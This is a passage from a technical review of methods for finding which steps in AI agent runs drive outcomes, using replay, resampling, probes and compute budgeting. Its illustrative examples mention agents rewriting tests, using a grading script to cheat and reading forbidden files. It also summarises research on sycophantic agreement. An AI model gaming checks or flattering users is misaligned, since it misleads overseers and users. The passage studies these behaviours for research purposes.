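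The replays are also deterministic, so one replay is enough to measure each effect. With a real agent, two replays with the same event removed could have different outcomes. The labels would be noisy unless each one was based on many continuations, which would take many times the compute. "Zero-replay" in the paper's title refers only to using the finished predictor, since producing its training data required replays.

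Most of the runs are converted from existing datasets of questions, arithmetic problems, summaries and short programs, rather than recorded from agents at work. Cha and colleagues also tested six families of runs written by a live agent, using Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Their linear scorer's ranking had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects, compared with 0.29 for centrality. But on two of the three task types, taking the last five events found about as many of the high-effect events. It is not known whether the ranking model would work on a 150-step coding run.

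### Reading the model's activations

A transcript doesn't record what happened inside the model, but if the model's weights are open, a researcher can recover much of it. Running the model once over the recorded text reproduces its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes at each token, up to small rounding differences. A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers. If a probe could recognise influential sentences, it could scan a whole transcript with little more compute than that single run.

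In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), Duszenko trained such probes to study why reasoning models agree with a user's wrong suggestion. He used more than 10,000 continuations from a distilled reasoning model to find *sycophantic anchors*, sentences that commit the model to agreeing with the user. A probe then detected these anchors from the activations with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 84.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second kind of model predicted the strength of the commitment and explained 74 percent of its variance.

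*Sycophantic Anchors* reports balanced accuracies between 74 and 85 percent across four models for distinguishing sycophantic anchors from anchors that commit the model to the correct answer. These scores don't measure how well anchors can be found among ordinary sentences. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the sycophantic anchors were concentrated in the first 5 to 15 percent of the reasoning, so a reader who looked for the cause near the final answer would probably miss them.

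Unlike a judge that reads the finished run, a probe can't be influenced by later steps when it scores a sentence. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at a sentence depend only on that sentence and what came before it. But a probe needs continuations for its training labels, access to the model's weights, and probably new training for each model and behaviour.

Even a fairly accurate probe would produce many false alarms when influential sentences are rare. Suppose one sentence in twenty is an anchor, and a probe correctly classifies 84.6 percent of anchors and the same share of other sentences. Only about 22 percent of the sentences it flags would be anchors. That is more than four times the rate for randomly chosen sentences, so the probe would still be a useful first filter for resampling. Duszenko's results concern sentences within a single answer, and training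 a probe for agent actions would first require a large set of replayed agent runs.

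## Testing whether selected steps beat random ones

A selector is worth using only if it does better than picking steps at random. People make three claims about selectors, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

- *Association:* steps with higher scores tend to have larger measured effects.
- *Ranking:* the score puts steps in the right order of influence.
- *Placement:* branching at the chosen steps gives better results than branching at other steps of the same runs, with the same number of reruns.

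Most of the evidence so far concerns association or ranking. Shen and colleagues found higher entropy at critical states, and the steps that Li and colleagues selected had one of the largest credits 28 percent of the time, against 10 percent for random steps. Cha and colleagues report a recall of 0.93, which measures ranking. Shen and colleagues also tested the choice of where to resample during training by comparing it with random forking, and *ToolAnchor* tested that choice for repair by comparing it with random rounds.

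A score can have a near-perfect association and no skill at ranking, as in this invented run of five steps.

| Step | Selector's score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 0.996 because both columns put step A far above the rest. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks, is 0 because the score ranks the other four steps in reverse order. The score would work well for choosing one step to branch from, but a researcher who wants four steps would get no help choosing the other three.

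### How well replay agrees with itself

Tests of association and ranking compare a selector's scores with effects measured by replay. Replay measurements are noisy, so Zhang measured the same steps twice in *Credit Without Ground Truth*.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, doing simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Zhang took 43 recorded runs and fixed four positions in each, spread from early to late, which gave 172 steps. At each step, the software restored the run and executed either the original action or one of four alternatives, and the agent then finished the task alone. Each action had 16 continuations in round A and 16 more, with new random seeds, in round B, for a total of 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520. A step's effect is its alternative contrast, computed with those four alternatives.

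Zhang then compared round B with the first 1, 3, 8 or 16 continuations per action from round A.

| Continuations per action in round A | Pearson | Spearman | Average difference between the two contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

More continuations made the numbers agree much better but barely improved agreement on the order of the steps. The gap of 0.41 between the two correlations at 16 continuations is unlikely to be chance (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.60). As in the invented run, a few steps with large effects probably keep the Pearson correlation high, while noise reorders the many steps with effects close to zero.

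The Spearman correlation of 0.330 pools all 172 steps, but a selector usually has to order the steps of a single run. The two rounds agreed better within runs. The median Spearman correlation was 0.600 across the 29 of 43 runs where Zhang could calculate it. Four steps give this value if the top two swap places between rounds and the bottom two do as well. In the other 14 runs, all four steps had the same effect in at least one round, so the correlation could not be calculated. Of the 258 pairs of steps from the same run, 108 were tied in at least one round. The two rounds put 103 of the remaining 150 pairs (69 percent) in the same order, compared with the half expected by chance.

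Only 3 of the 172 contrasts in round B had an interval that excluded zero. More steps than that may have mattered, because the intervals are very cautious. Zhang calculated an exact 99 percent interval for each of the five actions and combined their least favourable ends. Even a step where all 80 continuations fail gets an interval from −0.28 to 0.28, so an effect of 0.2 could easily go undetected. A measured contrast of zero is also weak evidence that a step doesn't matter. In an earlier collection with three continuations per action, 105 of the 172 contrasts were exactly zero, and 31 of those were nonzero in round B.

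When replay is the standard, this noise limits how highly a selector's scores can correlate with the measured effects. If two rounds of equal size have independent errors and correlate at r, a score that matched the true effects perfectly would correlate with either round at only √r. For the Pearson correlation, that limit is √0.736, or about 0.86. The formula is only a rough guide for ranks, but it suggests a limit of about 0.57 for the pooled Spearman correlation. A selector with a measured rank correlation of 0.4 could therefore track the true effects much better than that figure implies.

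The ceiling matters when interpreting two scores that Zhang tested against the earlier collection. The first was a rating of −1, 0 or 1 that a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each step as a judge. The second was *implicit credit*, which is based on the probability that the agent's model assigns to its own action once the prompt also contains the end of the run. The median rank correlation within runs was 0.114 for the judge, which is weak but probably not chance, and 0.019 for implicit credit. But the earlier collection's own pooled rank correlation with round B was only 0.063, so correlations this low aren't evidence that the scores are bad. In the 13 runs where Zhang could compare the judge's ratings with both the earlier collection and round B, the median correlation was 0.775 with each, though the interval for round B reaches down to 0. This small group isn't comparable with the 32 runs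 used to calculate the 0.114.

### The recovery test

Zhang tested placement on the 30 failed runs. Four selectors each chose one of a run's four positions: the one where the model had been least confident of its text, the one with the lowest implicit credit, the one with the lowest judge rating, and one fixed at random. At the chosen position, the procedure took the alternative with the most successes in round A. Round B then measured how often that alternative succeeded and how often the agent succeeded when it repeated its original action.

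| Position chosen by | Success with the chosen alternative | Success with the original action repeated | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 |
| Lowest confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest implicit credit | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge rating | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |

At the low-confidence positions, the alternative action beat the original by 8.54 points (interval 0.6 to 20.6). The implicit-credit result doesn't independently confirm this, because the two selectors chose the same position in 23 of the 30 runs.

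The gain of 8.54 points shows that a different action helped at those positions. It can't show that the selector chose them well, because both actions in the comparison start from the same position. If an alternative would have helped just as much at any other position, the gain would be the same. Zhang separates the 8.54 points into three parts:

- 3.75 points are the average gain over all four positions, which a random choice would also get.
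- 2.45 points arise because repeating the original action went unusually badly at the low-confidence positions, succeeding 1.7 percent of the time instead of the average 4.1 percent.
- 2.34 points arise because the chosen alternative succeeded more often at those positions than at the average one, 10.2 percent against 7.9 percent.

For someone repairing a run, only the 2.34 points count in the selector's favour, because the goal is for the repaired run to succeed more often. The 2.45 points are more relevant to someone explaining a run. Zhang's figures imply that the average alternative succeeded about 4.3 percent of the time at the low-confidence positions and 4.5 percent over all positions, so alternatives did about equally well in both cases. The original action did worse at the low-confidence positions. The average contrast was −2.6 points there and −0.4 points overall, which suggests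 that low-confidence actions tend to be slightly harmful. The evidence is weak, though, because the original action's 1.7 percent success rate at those positions comes from only 8 successes in 480 continuations.

In the direct test of placement, the chosen alternatives succeeded 10.2 percent of the time at low-confidence positions and 6.9 percent at random ones. The advantage is 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, which includes zero. Each side had 480 continuations, but continuations of the same run tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty depends mostly on the number of runs, which was 30. The randomly chosen positions also happened to do slightly worse than the average of all four positions. Measured against that average, the advantage shrinks to 2.34 points, and its interval also includes zero.

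These results leave open whether low confidence is a good selector. The interval includes both a small disadvantage and a 13-point advantage, which would triple the success rate. Zhang estimated that, if other runs vary as these did, a test on 30 runs would detect a true 5-point advantage only about 46 percent of the time, and a test on 80 runs about 92 percent of the time. The setting also limited how much a selector could improve on random choice. There were only four positions to choose from, so low confidence and random choice picked the same branch in 9 of the 30 runs, which made the difference between them zero in those runs. The agent also failed nearly every time whatever it did, so few positions can have had much influence on the outcome.

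A follow-up let the implicit credit score choose among all eligible positions, between 36 and 50 per run, and measured the results with new continuations. The chosen alternatives succeeded 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent when the score chose among the original four positions. Zhang gives no interval for that difference, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, this may be because the lowest of about 44 noisy scores is more often low by accident than the lowest of four. Computing the score without information about how the run ended made no detectable difference with either set of positions.

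### The largest estimate is usually too large

Zhang chose alternatives with round A and measured them with round B because using the same round for both would overstate the gain. Suppose that the original action and all four alternatives at a step succeed exactly 10 percent of the time. With 16 continuations each, the best-scoring alternative will show a success rate of about 18 percent on average, which would suggest a gain of 8 points over the original action where there is none. In 16 fresh continuations, the same alternative would succeed 10 percent of the time on average, the same as the original action.

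The *winner's curse* arises because picking the best estimate without splitting the sample favours options with positive random errors, according to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026). *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies the same problem when a noisy judge picks the best of several answers. The winner's recorded score tends to rise with the number of candidates, even if they are all equally good.

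A researcher who resamples every step of a run and reports the one with the largest effect tends to overestimate that effect, because the same continuations are used to choose the step and to measure it. A selector that uses only entropy or the transcript avoids this bias because it doesn't use those continuations. The bias returns if someone tries ten such selectors on the same 30 runs and reports the best.

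*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) estimates how much of a winner's lead is real by multiplying the measured lead by

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard error of each estimate. Suppose the true importances in a run have a standard deviation of 0.10 around zero. With two banks of 20 and an outcome rate near one half, the standard error is about 0.16. A step with a measured importance of 0.40 then has an expected true importance of only about 0.11. With banks of 100, the figure would be 0.27. The formula works best if the true values follow a bell curve. If nearly all steps have no influence and one has a great deal, it shrinks that one too much.

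Drawing fresh continuations at the winning step is the simpler remedy, but a researcher who can't draw more can split the existing ones. Shah and Li describe a case with three scores per candidate, in which two are used to choose the winner and the third to measure it. This is repeated so that each score is used once for measurement. Averaging the three results gives an unbiased estimate for choices based on two scores. They prove that no estimate from those three scores alone can be unbiased in general for choices based on all three, though one fresh score of the winner is enough. With 20 continuations per bank, a researcher could use ten to choose the step and the other ten to measure it, then swap the halves and average the two results. The two halves may lead to different choices, which suggests that the ranking is unreliable.

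### Controls that separate place from luck

Repeating the original action controls for luck after the branch, which can account for most of an apparent gain. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) tested game-playing agents that are not language models. From time to time, the software copied the game, let the agent play seven continuations of 20 steps each, and carried on from the best one. This raised the score by 12.8 percent in the main setting, the survival game Craftax. But at 84.9 percent of the branching points, all seven continuations began with the same action, so most of the gain came from luckier continuations of a choice the agent had already made.

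The random steps also need a comparable change. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) reran discussions among a committee of language models from points where the top two options for the next token were nearly tied. Replays that changed nothing typically led to no later difference. All 15 selected branches changed the later text, and three changed the final decision. But branches in random directions could also affect later text when their initial change was of similar size. A near-tie therefore makes a change more likely, but it may not make the change more consequential. If redraws at random steps mostly repeat the original action, a selector can beat them just by finding places where the action changes. That helps when the aim is to find large resampling importance, but it wouldn't show that the selected choices matter more once the agent makes them differently.

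In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test whether training credit should go to particular steps. Their agents handle retail customer requests, and a program checks the final state of the database. Concentrating the credit on the turns that changed the database led to worse results than spreading it evenly. In a shuffled control, the same concentrated credit went to random turns, and the results were about equally bad. The two concentrated versions differed by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a null result without claiming that the versions are equivalent. The harm seems to come from concentrating the credit rather than from choosing the wrong turns, since success took five to eight dependent tool calls and the credit usually landed on one.

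Choosing where to branch can work better than branching at random, but a plausible rule can also do worse. *ReMAP* (2026) compared two rules with random branching on 192 prompts, using equal budgets. The model in these tests could request global or local visual memories while it reasoned, and each method was scored on how often its branches led to useful differences in requests and reward. Branching where the model was most uncertain about these requests scored 0.143, random branching scored 0.084, and a rule based on changes in entropy, adapted from another training method, scored 0.067.

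In *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), agents trained on forks chosen partly by entropy had higher success rates than agents trained on random forks, by 7.1 percentage points on familiar ALFWorld tasks and 9.0 on unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of fork came from the same eligible positions, so this is a fair test of placement. The result is much clearer than Zhang's in the same simulation, but like any training gain, it is only indirect evidence that the chosen steps had more influence.

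### Designing a selector test

When the goal is to explain runs, a test should begin with tasks where the outcome could go either way. The researcher draws the runs without looking at their outcomes, then fixes the outcome measure, the eligible steps and the number of steps each selector may choose. Random selection draws from the same eligible steps. Averaging its results over many draws, or over every eligible step if they all have banks, keeps one lucky or unlucky draw from deciding the result.

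A selector may beat random steps without using anything specific to the individual run, for example if early searches usually matter most. A shuffled control can test for this by resampling each run at the relative positions the selector chose in another run. If those positions do just as well, the selector's advantage comes from where influential steps tend to be, and a fixed rule could replace it. A similar check compares the selected steps with random steps that have the same type of action.

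At every chosen step, the researcher draws two independent sets of banks, calculates the importance from each, and multiplies the two estimates. The expected product is the square of the true importance, so the products average to zero for a step with no influence. Averaging the absolute values of the estimates would count noise as importance, since an estimate for such a step is rarely exactly zero. A single product is very noisy, so this measure is useful only as an average over many runs.

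As derived earlier, the squared importances of the steps in a run sum to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the outcome rate. With p = 0.5 and 40 steps, the average sum is 0.25, and five random steps together contribute 0.031 of it on average. If the five steps a selector picks together contribute 0.125 on average, they account for half of the measurable influence but only one eighth of the steps.

A test of repair compares success rates after replacing actions at selected steps and at random steps. Both groups need the same rule for choosing the replacement action, fresh continuations to measure its success rate, and an equal number of reruns of the original action. If only the selected steps used a better model to choose replacements, any improvement due to that model would be wrongly attributed to the selector.

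The uncertainty in a selector's advantage over random has to be estimated by resampling whole runs, because steps and continuations from the same run are not independent. The researcher also decides beforehand how large an advantage would matter and collects enough runs to detect it. To claim that a selector is no better than random, the researcher would need an interval that lies entirely below that margin. Zhang set the margin at 5 points, but the interval for the low-confidence selector extends to 13.3, so it does not support that claim.

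## Spending a limited number of reruns on a long run

Suppose an agent has finished a run of 200 steps, and a researcher wants 20 continuations from just before every step. If continuations last about as long as the rest of the original run, each one takes about 200 steps from step 1, 199 from step 2, and a single step from step 200. The total is 20 × (200 + 199 + … + 1) = 402,000 agent steps, which equals 2,010 full runs.

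For a run of T steps, sampling K continuations from just before step i takes K(T − i + 1) agent steps. Doing this at every step takes KT(T + 1)/2 agent steps, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the total.

Testing only a few steps takes far less compute than testing all of them. A continuation from the middle of the run takes about half as many steps as a full run. Testing five separate steps near the middle requires a bank of 20 continuations before and after each one, and these ten banks take as much compute as 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 full runs. If the five steps are consecutive, neighbouring steps share a bank, so six banks are enough and the total falls to 60 full runs. Banks later in the run take less compute, with a bank of 20 equivalent to 19.1 full runs at step 10 but only 1.1 at step 190.

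### Rereading and restoring

Counting steps understates the computation a late continuation needs, because the model rereads the whole record at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, a continuation from step 101 of a 200-step run takes half the steps of a full run, but the model reads 75 percent as much text. For 20 continuations from every step, the model reads as much text as in 2,673 full runs.

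All the continuations in a bank begin with exactly the same text, so a server can avoid most of the rereading by processing that text once and reusing the intermediate results. Nakash and colleagues point out that separate full runs rarely allow this, because their openings are similar in meaning but worded differently.

With branching, the agent also doesn't have to generate the opening again. On the airline tasks, Nakash and colleagues used 715,000 tokens for four full conversations per task, and 658,000 for two full conversations and two branches. The reduction was only 8 percent, partly because two of the four conversations were still complete, and probably also because the customer messages chosen for branching came fairly early. Both versions found failures in 40 tasks.

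Restoring the environment also takes compute. In the main experiment of Li and colleagues, branches produced about 35 percent of the generated tokens but used 41 percent of the GPU time. To test the effect of this overhead, they multiplied the compute needed for saving, restoring and replaying while holding the total at 48 H100-hours. The trained agent solved 36.2 percent of the test problems at the normal overhead, 34.8 percent at twice the overhead and 33.2 percent at four times the overhead, when it no longer beat ordinary training, which reached 33.4 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, but the decline makes sense because the same total compute allowed about 6,000 original runs at the normal overhead and only 2,760 at the highest.

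### How many continuations a bank needs

When the outcome rate is near one half, the difference in outcome rate between two banks of K continuations has a standard error of √(0.5/K), or 0.10 for K = 50. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. The table also gives the smallest true effect that a test would detect 80 percent of the time, first for a single step chosen in advance and then for any one of 200 steps.

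| Continuations per bank | Standard error | Detectable effect, one step tested | Detectable effect, 200 steps tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The last column is higher because it corrects for the false alarms that come from testing many steps. If none of the 200 steps had an influence, tests at the 5 percent level would still flag about 10 of them. The usual correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests, so an estimate has to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2. With five steps, the threshold is 2.6 standard errors, and banks of 50 can detect an effect of about 0.34. Choosing a few steps beforehand therefore saves reruns and makes each test more sensitive, as long as the choice doesn't use the continuations.

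When neighbouring steps share a bank, a sampling error in that bank shifts their estimated effects in opposite directions. If the bank between steps 60 and 61 is, by chance, 0.20 too high, step 60 seems to raise the rate by 0.20 and step 61 seems to lower it by the same amount. A researcher who sees a jump followed immediately by an equal drop should redraw the bank between them before trying to explain either change.

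Testing one step in the middle of a run with two banks of K continuations takes the equivalent of about K full runs, since each of the 2K continuations is half a run long. Detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 100 runs, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 1,600. Generating 20 continuations at every step takes 2,010 runs. The same number of runs could instead generate 402 continuations in each of the ten banks around five middle steps, giving each step's estimated effect a standard error of 0.035.

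### More steps or more continuations per step

Li and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of branches when the goal is training. They varied how many steps they branched from and how many alternatives they tried at each, using 48 H100-hours for each version. The last column is the signal-to-noise ratio of the credits, relative to ordinary training.

| Branches per run | Problems solved | Signal-to-noise ratio |
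|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of 4 steps | 36.2% | 2.1 |
| 2 at each of 2 steps | 35.8% | 2.35 |
| 4 at 1 step | 35.0% | 2.8 |
| 2 at each of 4 steps | 36.6% | 2.55 |

Spreading four branches per run over more steps gave a better agent, although concentrating them on fewer steps gave cleaner credits. The evidence is thin, because Li and colleagues trained each version only once and the best version solved only eight more of the 500 test problems than the worst. They say the comparison can't show whether the 0.4-point gain from doubling the branches is real.

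There is a statistical reason to expect this direction when training pools many runs. Suppose a researcher wants the average effect of n steps and has N continuations to divide equally among them, so that each step gets K = N/n. If b is the standard deviation of the true effects across steps and w is the noise of a single comparison, the variance of the estimated average is

(b² + w²/K)/n = b²/n + w²/N.

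The second term depends only on the total number of continuations. The first shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the best plan is to run one continuation at each of as many steps as possible. A researcher explaining one step of one run can't average over steps, so the error is w/√K, and only more continuations at that step will reduce it.

Adding branches reduced the noise in the credits less than their number might suggest, because the original run still contributed only one outcome. If each outcome on either side has variance v, the difference with K branches has variance v + v/K. Going from one branch to four lowers this from 2v to 1.25v, and no number of branches can lower it below v. To explain a run, the researcher should therefore divide the continuations about equally between the two banks being compared.

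Branching from more steps also brought diminishing returns. In a separate comparison that didn't equalise computing time, branching from one step per run gained 2.2 points over no branching, four steps gained 5.3, and sixteen gained 5.6. That may be because the selector takes the most promising steps first, or because there is little left to learn from a run after branching from four steps.

### From coarse to fine

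Because importances add up, a researcher can find a large effect without testing every step. In a 200-step run, eight banks from just before steps 1, 26, 51 and so on to 176 divide the run into eight segments of 25 steps. The observed outcome serves as the endpoint of the last segment. If the rate changes most across steps 101 to 125, four banks inside that segment divide it into five parts of five steps. Four more banks inside the part with the largest change then isolate single steps.

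This search takes 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 banks instead of 200. With 20 continuations in each bank, the first round takes as much compute as 90 full runs and the two later rounds take 35 each, so the total is 160 instead of 2,010. Most of the reduction comes from skipping stretches where nothing happens, which should be most of the run if only a few steps have a large influence.

The first round uses the most reruns, and a mistake there does the most harm because choosing the wrong segment wastes all the later reruns. With banks of 20, a segment with no influence can easily show a change of 0.25. It is probably better to use banks of 50 and to follow up two segments if their changes are close.

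A coarse search can also miss steps whose effects cancel. Suppose the agent finds the grading script at step 30, which raises the cheating rate by 0.30, and at step 45 reads a rule against using it, which lowers the rate by 0.30. The banks before steps 26 and 51 would show about the same cheating rate, so the researcher would skip the segment. One more bank in the middle of each of the seven segments that showed little change would reveal this case. With 20 continuations per bank, the seven banks would take about as much compute as 72 full runs and would usually reveal only large changes.

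In an unselected sample of runs, the importances of different steps are uncorrelated, so effects within a segment reinforce one another as much as they cancel. But it is risky to draw conclusions about one particular run from a segment whose ends happen to match, because the effects inside it may have cancelled.

### Searching backward from the end

Rerunning an agent from a late step takes less compute because fewer steps remain. *BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts near the end of a run when training agents that answer questions by searching. After a failed run, the software goes back to just before the last step and lets the agent try again. If no attempt succeeds, it goes back one step further, continuing until an attempt succeeds or its budget runs out. After a successful run, it searches the same way for an attempt that fails.

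The budget depends on how hard the question is. If the agent answered correctly in all its initial runs, the software draws one branch from the last step. If a run failed and the agent's average score on that question was below 0.5, the software goes back as far as the third-to-last step and draws up to two branches at each step. In all other cases, it stops at the second-to-last step. Even the longest search takes only about 2 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 12 agent steps.

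Zhao and colleagues chose the end of the run after resampling 32 continuations from just before the final answer. The share of questions with at least one correct continuation was 10 to 25 percent higher than the share answered correctly on a single try. This shows that many runs were still recoverable, but even if the agent had only a 3 percent chance of success on each try, it would succeed at least once in 32 tries 62 percent of the time.

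A 7-billion-parameter model trained with *BranPO* averaged an F1 score of 53.2 across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 48.7 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Each training round took about as long as with GRPO, at 429 seconds compared with 439. The extra branches increased sampling time from 108 to 191 seconds, but updating the model took 182 seconds instead of 251 because there was less data to process.

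Zhao and colleagues also varied the limits on the search. In their results, making more attempts at one step seems to work better, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

| Largest number of branches | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 50.7 |
| 2 at the last step | 50.6 |
| 4 at the last step | 53.1 |
| 2 at each of the last 2 steps | 51.5 |
| 2 at each of the last 3 steps | 53.6 |
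| 4 at each of the last 3 steps | 53.8 |

The two experiments are hard to compare. Li and colleagues choose steps anywhere in the run and learn from every branch. Zhao and colleagues need a branch with a different outcome and discard the others, so they benefit more from repeated attempts at a promising step. The limits in the table are also maximums, because a search stops once it succeeds. The scores rise unevenly and have no measure of variation between training runs. Neither experiment establishes how to divide branches in general.

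The backward search would be a misleading way to explain a run. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 percent of continuations from each of the last three steps, so none of these steps changes the average success rate. With two attempts per step, the search finds a success in 88 percent of failed runs, and in 51 percent it stops at the last step because it looks there first. To measure influence, the researcher has to sample a fixed number of continuations at each step and count all of them, including those that end like the original.

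The search also takes many agent steps when the decisive step is early. On LongRCA Bench, the median distance to the marked error is 48 steps. Going back that far with two branches at each step takes about 2,450 agent steps, equal to 16 runs of average length on that benchmark, and two branches per step are far too few for a useful measurement. For longer tasks, Zhao and colleagues divide the run into segments and go back one segment at a time. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps and four segments, this version succeeded on 93.6 percent of tasks, compared with 77.6 percent for GRPO and 90.8 percent for GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps.

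### Letting early results direct later reruns

The difficulty-based budget in *BranPO* is a simple form of adaptive allocation, which uses the results so far to decide where the next reruns go. Removing it lowered the average F1 of a 4-billion-parameter model from 54.6 to 52.7. The ablation reports only scores, so the drop might come from the number of branches as well as their placement. *Divergent Paths* mentions AERO, a related method for ordinary training that adapts the number of runs to avoid groups that all end the same way, since the model learns nothing from them.

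Statisticians study how to find the best of several options with limited trials as the *multi-armed bandit* problem. One standard approach, successive halving, suits the search for influential steps. With 16 candidate steps near the middle of a run and a budget of 640 full runs, an equal split gives each bank 40 continuations. Successive halving starts with 10 per bank, keeps the eight steps with the largest apparent effects and adds 20 to each of their banks, then keeps four and adds 40, then keeps two and adds 80. Each round uses the equivalent of 160 full runs. The two finalists end up with 150 continuations per bank and a standard error of 0.06, compared with 0.11 under the equal split.

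But ten continuations are too few to eliminate a step reliably. If one of the 16 steps has a true effect of 0.30 and the others have none, the first round has a nearly one in four chance of removing it. Starting with fewer candidates and more continuations for each is safer. The final estimates should also use only the 80 continuations from the last round, because the earlier ones were used to choose which steps reached it.

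### Reruns that repeat one another

Several high-scoring steps may belong to a single decision. For example, a coding agent that has decided to rewrite a test might open it, change it and check the change in three consecutive steps. A selector that scores steps one at a time could choose all three. The researcher can measure their combined importance with one set of reruns from before the first step and another from after the third, and needs the two sets in between only if the combined importance is large.

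A selector can avoid such groups by penalising similarity. Cha and colleagues give a set A of events the score

F(A) = Σ S(t) − γ Σ sim(t, u)

where S(t) is the predicted effect of event t, sim(t, u) is the similarity of two chosen events, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the second sum covers every pair in A. Finding the best set would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so they use a *greedy* procedure that repeatedly adds the event with the largest net gain.

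Suppose events A, B and C have predicted effects of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With γ = 0.5, the procedure takes A first. Adding B would then gain 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 and adding C would gain 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it takes C next. The greedy choice works well here because the gain from adding an event never increases as the set grows, a property called *submodularity*. If adding an event also never lowers the total, a classical result guarantees the greedy procedure at least 63 percent of the best possible score. The guarantee covers only the predicted score, so the chosen steps may still have no influence.

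How to measure similarity is less clear. An agent may run the same test command before and after a crucial edit, and comparing only the text would make the two steps look like duplicates. Searching for a file and then opening it look different but may carry out one decision. A penalty would probably work better if it also depended on how close together two steps are and whether one merely uses the result of the other.

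Alternatives at a single step can be duplicates too, so Nakash and colleagues keep only the least similar of their three customer messages. To check that this leads to different conversations, they continued from all three. After the replaced message, the new conversation's average similarity to the original was 0.74 for the least similar message, 0.80 for the next and 0.85 for the most similar. Writing the versions and choosing the message to replace made up well under 1 percent of the total cost.

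That is sensible for finding failures, but it would bias an estimate of resampling importance, which requires the agent's alternatives to appear as often as the agent would choose them. A researcher can instead group redraws that do the same thing and avoid running the same action twice. The agent in the earlier example runs the tests before submitting in 95 percent of draws, and this step has a contrast of 0.80 but an importance of only 0.04. In a bank of 20 continuations from before this step, only about one does anything different. The estimated importance has a standard error of 0.10, more than twice the importance itself, so the estimate is useless.

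Suppose the researcher instead redraws only the next response, about 400 times, without running any tools. About 20 of those responses will do something other than run the tests. The researcher continues those 20 to the end and also draws 20 continuations after the original action. In a deterministic environment, the importance is the share of different responses multiplied by the contrast, and its standard error is now about 0.01. This takes the same number of full continuations as before. If the step is in the middle of a 200-step run, the 400 single responses add about a tenth to the number of agent steps.

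A branch can rejoin the original path, as when an agent opens the documentation first and then the same test file it opened in the original run. The researcher could then stop the branch and use the outcome rate already measured after the original step. This shortcut is an approximation because the agent's record now includes the documentation, even though the files may match exactly. It needs testing on some complete continuations before anyone relies on it.

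### Stopping continuations early

A continuation can stop once its outcome is certain. If the outcome measure is whether the agent ever reads a forbidden file, nothing after the first read can change the outcome. A continuation in which the agent edits a test needs to keep running, because the agent may restore the test before submitting.

*Divergent Paths* predicts the outcome of unfinished runs. A text encoder turns each action and each result into a list of numbers, and a small trained model combines these lists into a single point for the whole run. This point is compared with two others, the average for successful runs of the same task and the average for failed ones. The prediction is more confident when the unfinished run lies closer to one of these averages.

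With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the method stopped 45 percent of runs early on the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench and was right about 84 percent of them, which saved 20 percent of all steps. On BFCLv3, a tool-use benchmark, it stopped 37 percent of runs, was right about 90 percent of them and saved 16 percent of steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings, but accuracy fell to 74 and 77 percent. Predictions on the medical benchmark AgentClinic were close to chance at every threshold. The model also failed to transfer to benchmarks it wasn't trained on, so using it on a new kind of task would first require collecting completed runs to train it.

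In training, wrong predictions reduce performance somewhat. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 20.8 percent of retail customer-service tasks before training and 35.0 percent after ordinary GRPO. With cautious early stopping, training used 10 percent less compute and the model solved 35.6 percent. Two more aggressive versions used reference runs that another model had produced in advance. One used 47 percent less compute and reached 31.9 percent, and the other used 63 percent less and reached 28.3 percent. *Divergent Paths* describes the first of these as comparable to the baseline because its average is within one standard deviation. With three training runs each, though, this comparison can't rule out a real loss of three points.

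The danger is greater when measuring influence, because the predictor learns which actions tend to accompany success or failure. If failed runs often include opening the test file, it may predict failure whenever it sees that action, and the action would then seem influential even if it had no effect. At the Tau2-Bench accuracy, the predictor would assign the wrong outcome to about 7 percent of all continuations. If all the errors in one bank pointed the same way and the other bank had none, they would create an apparent effect of 0.07.

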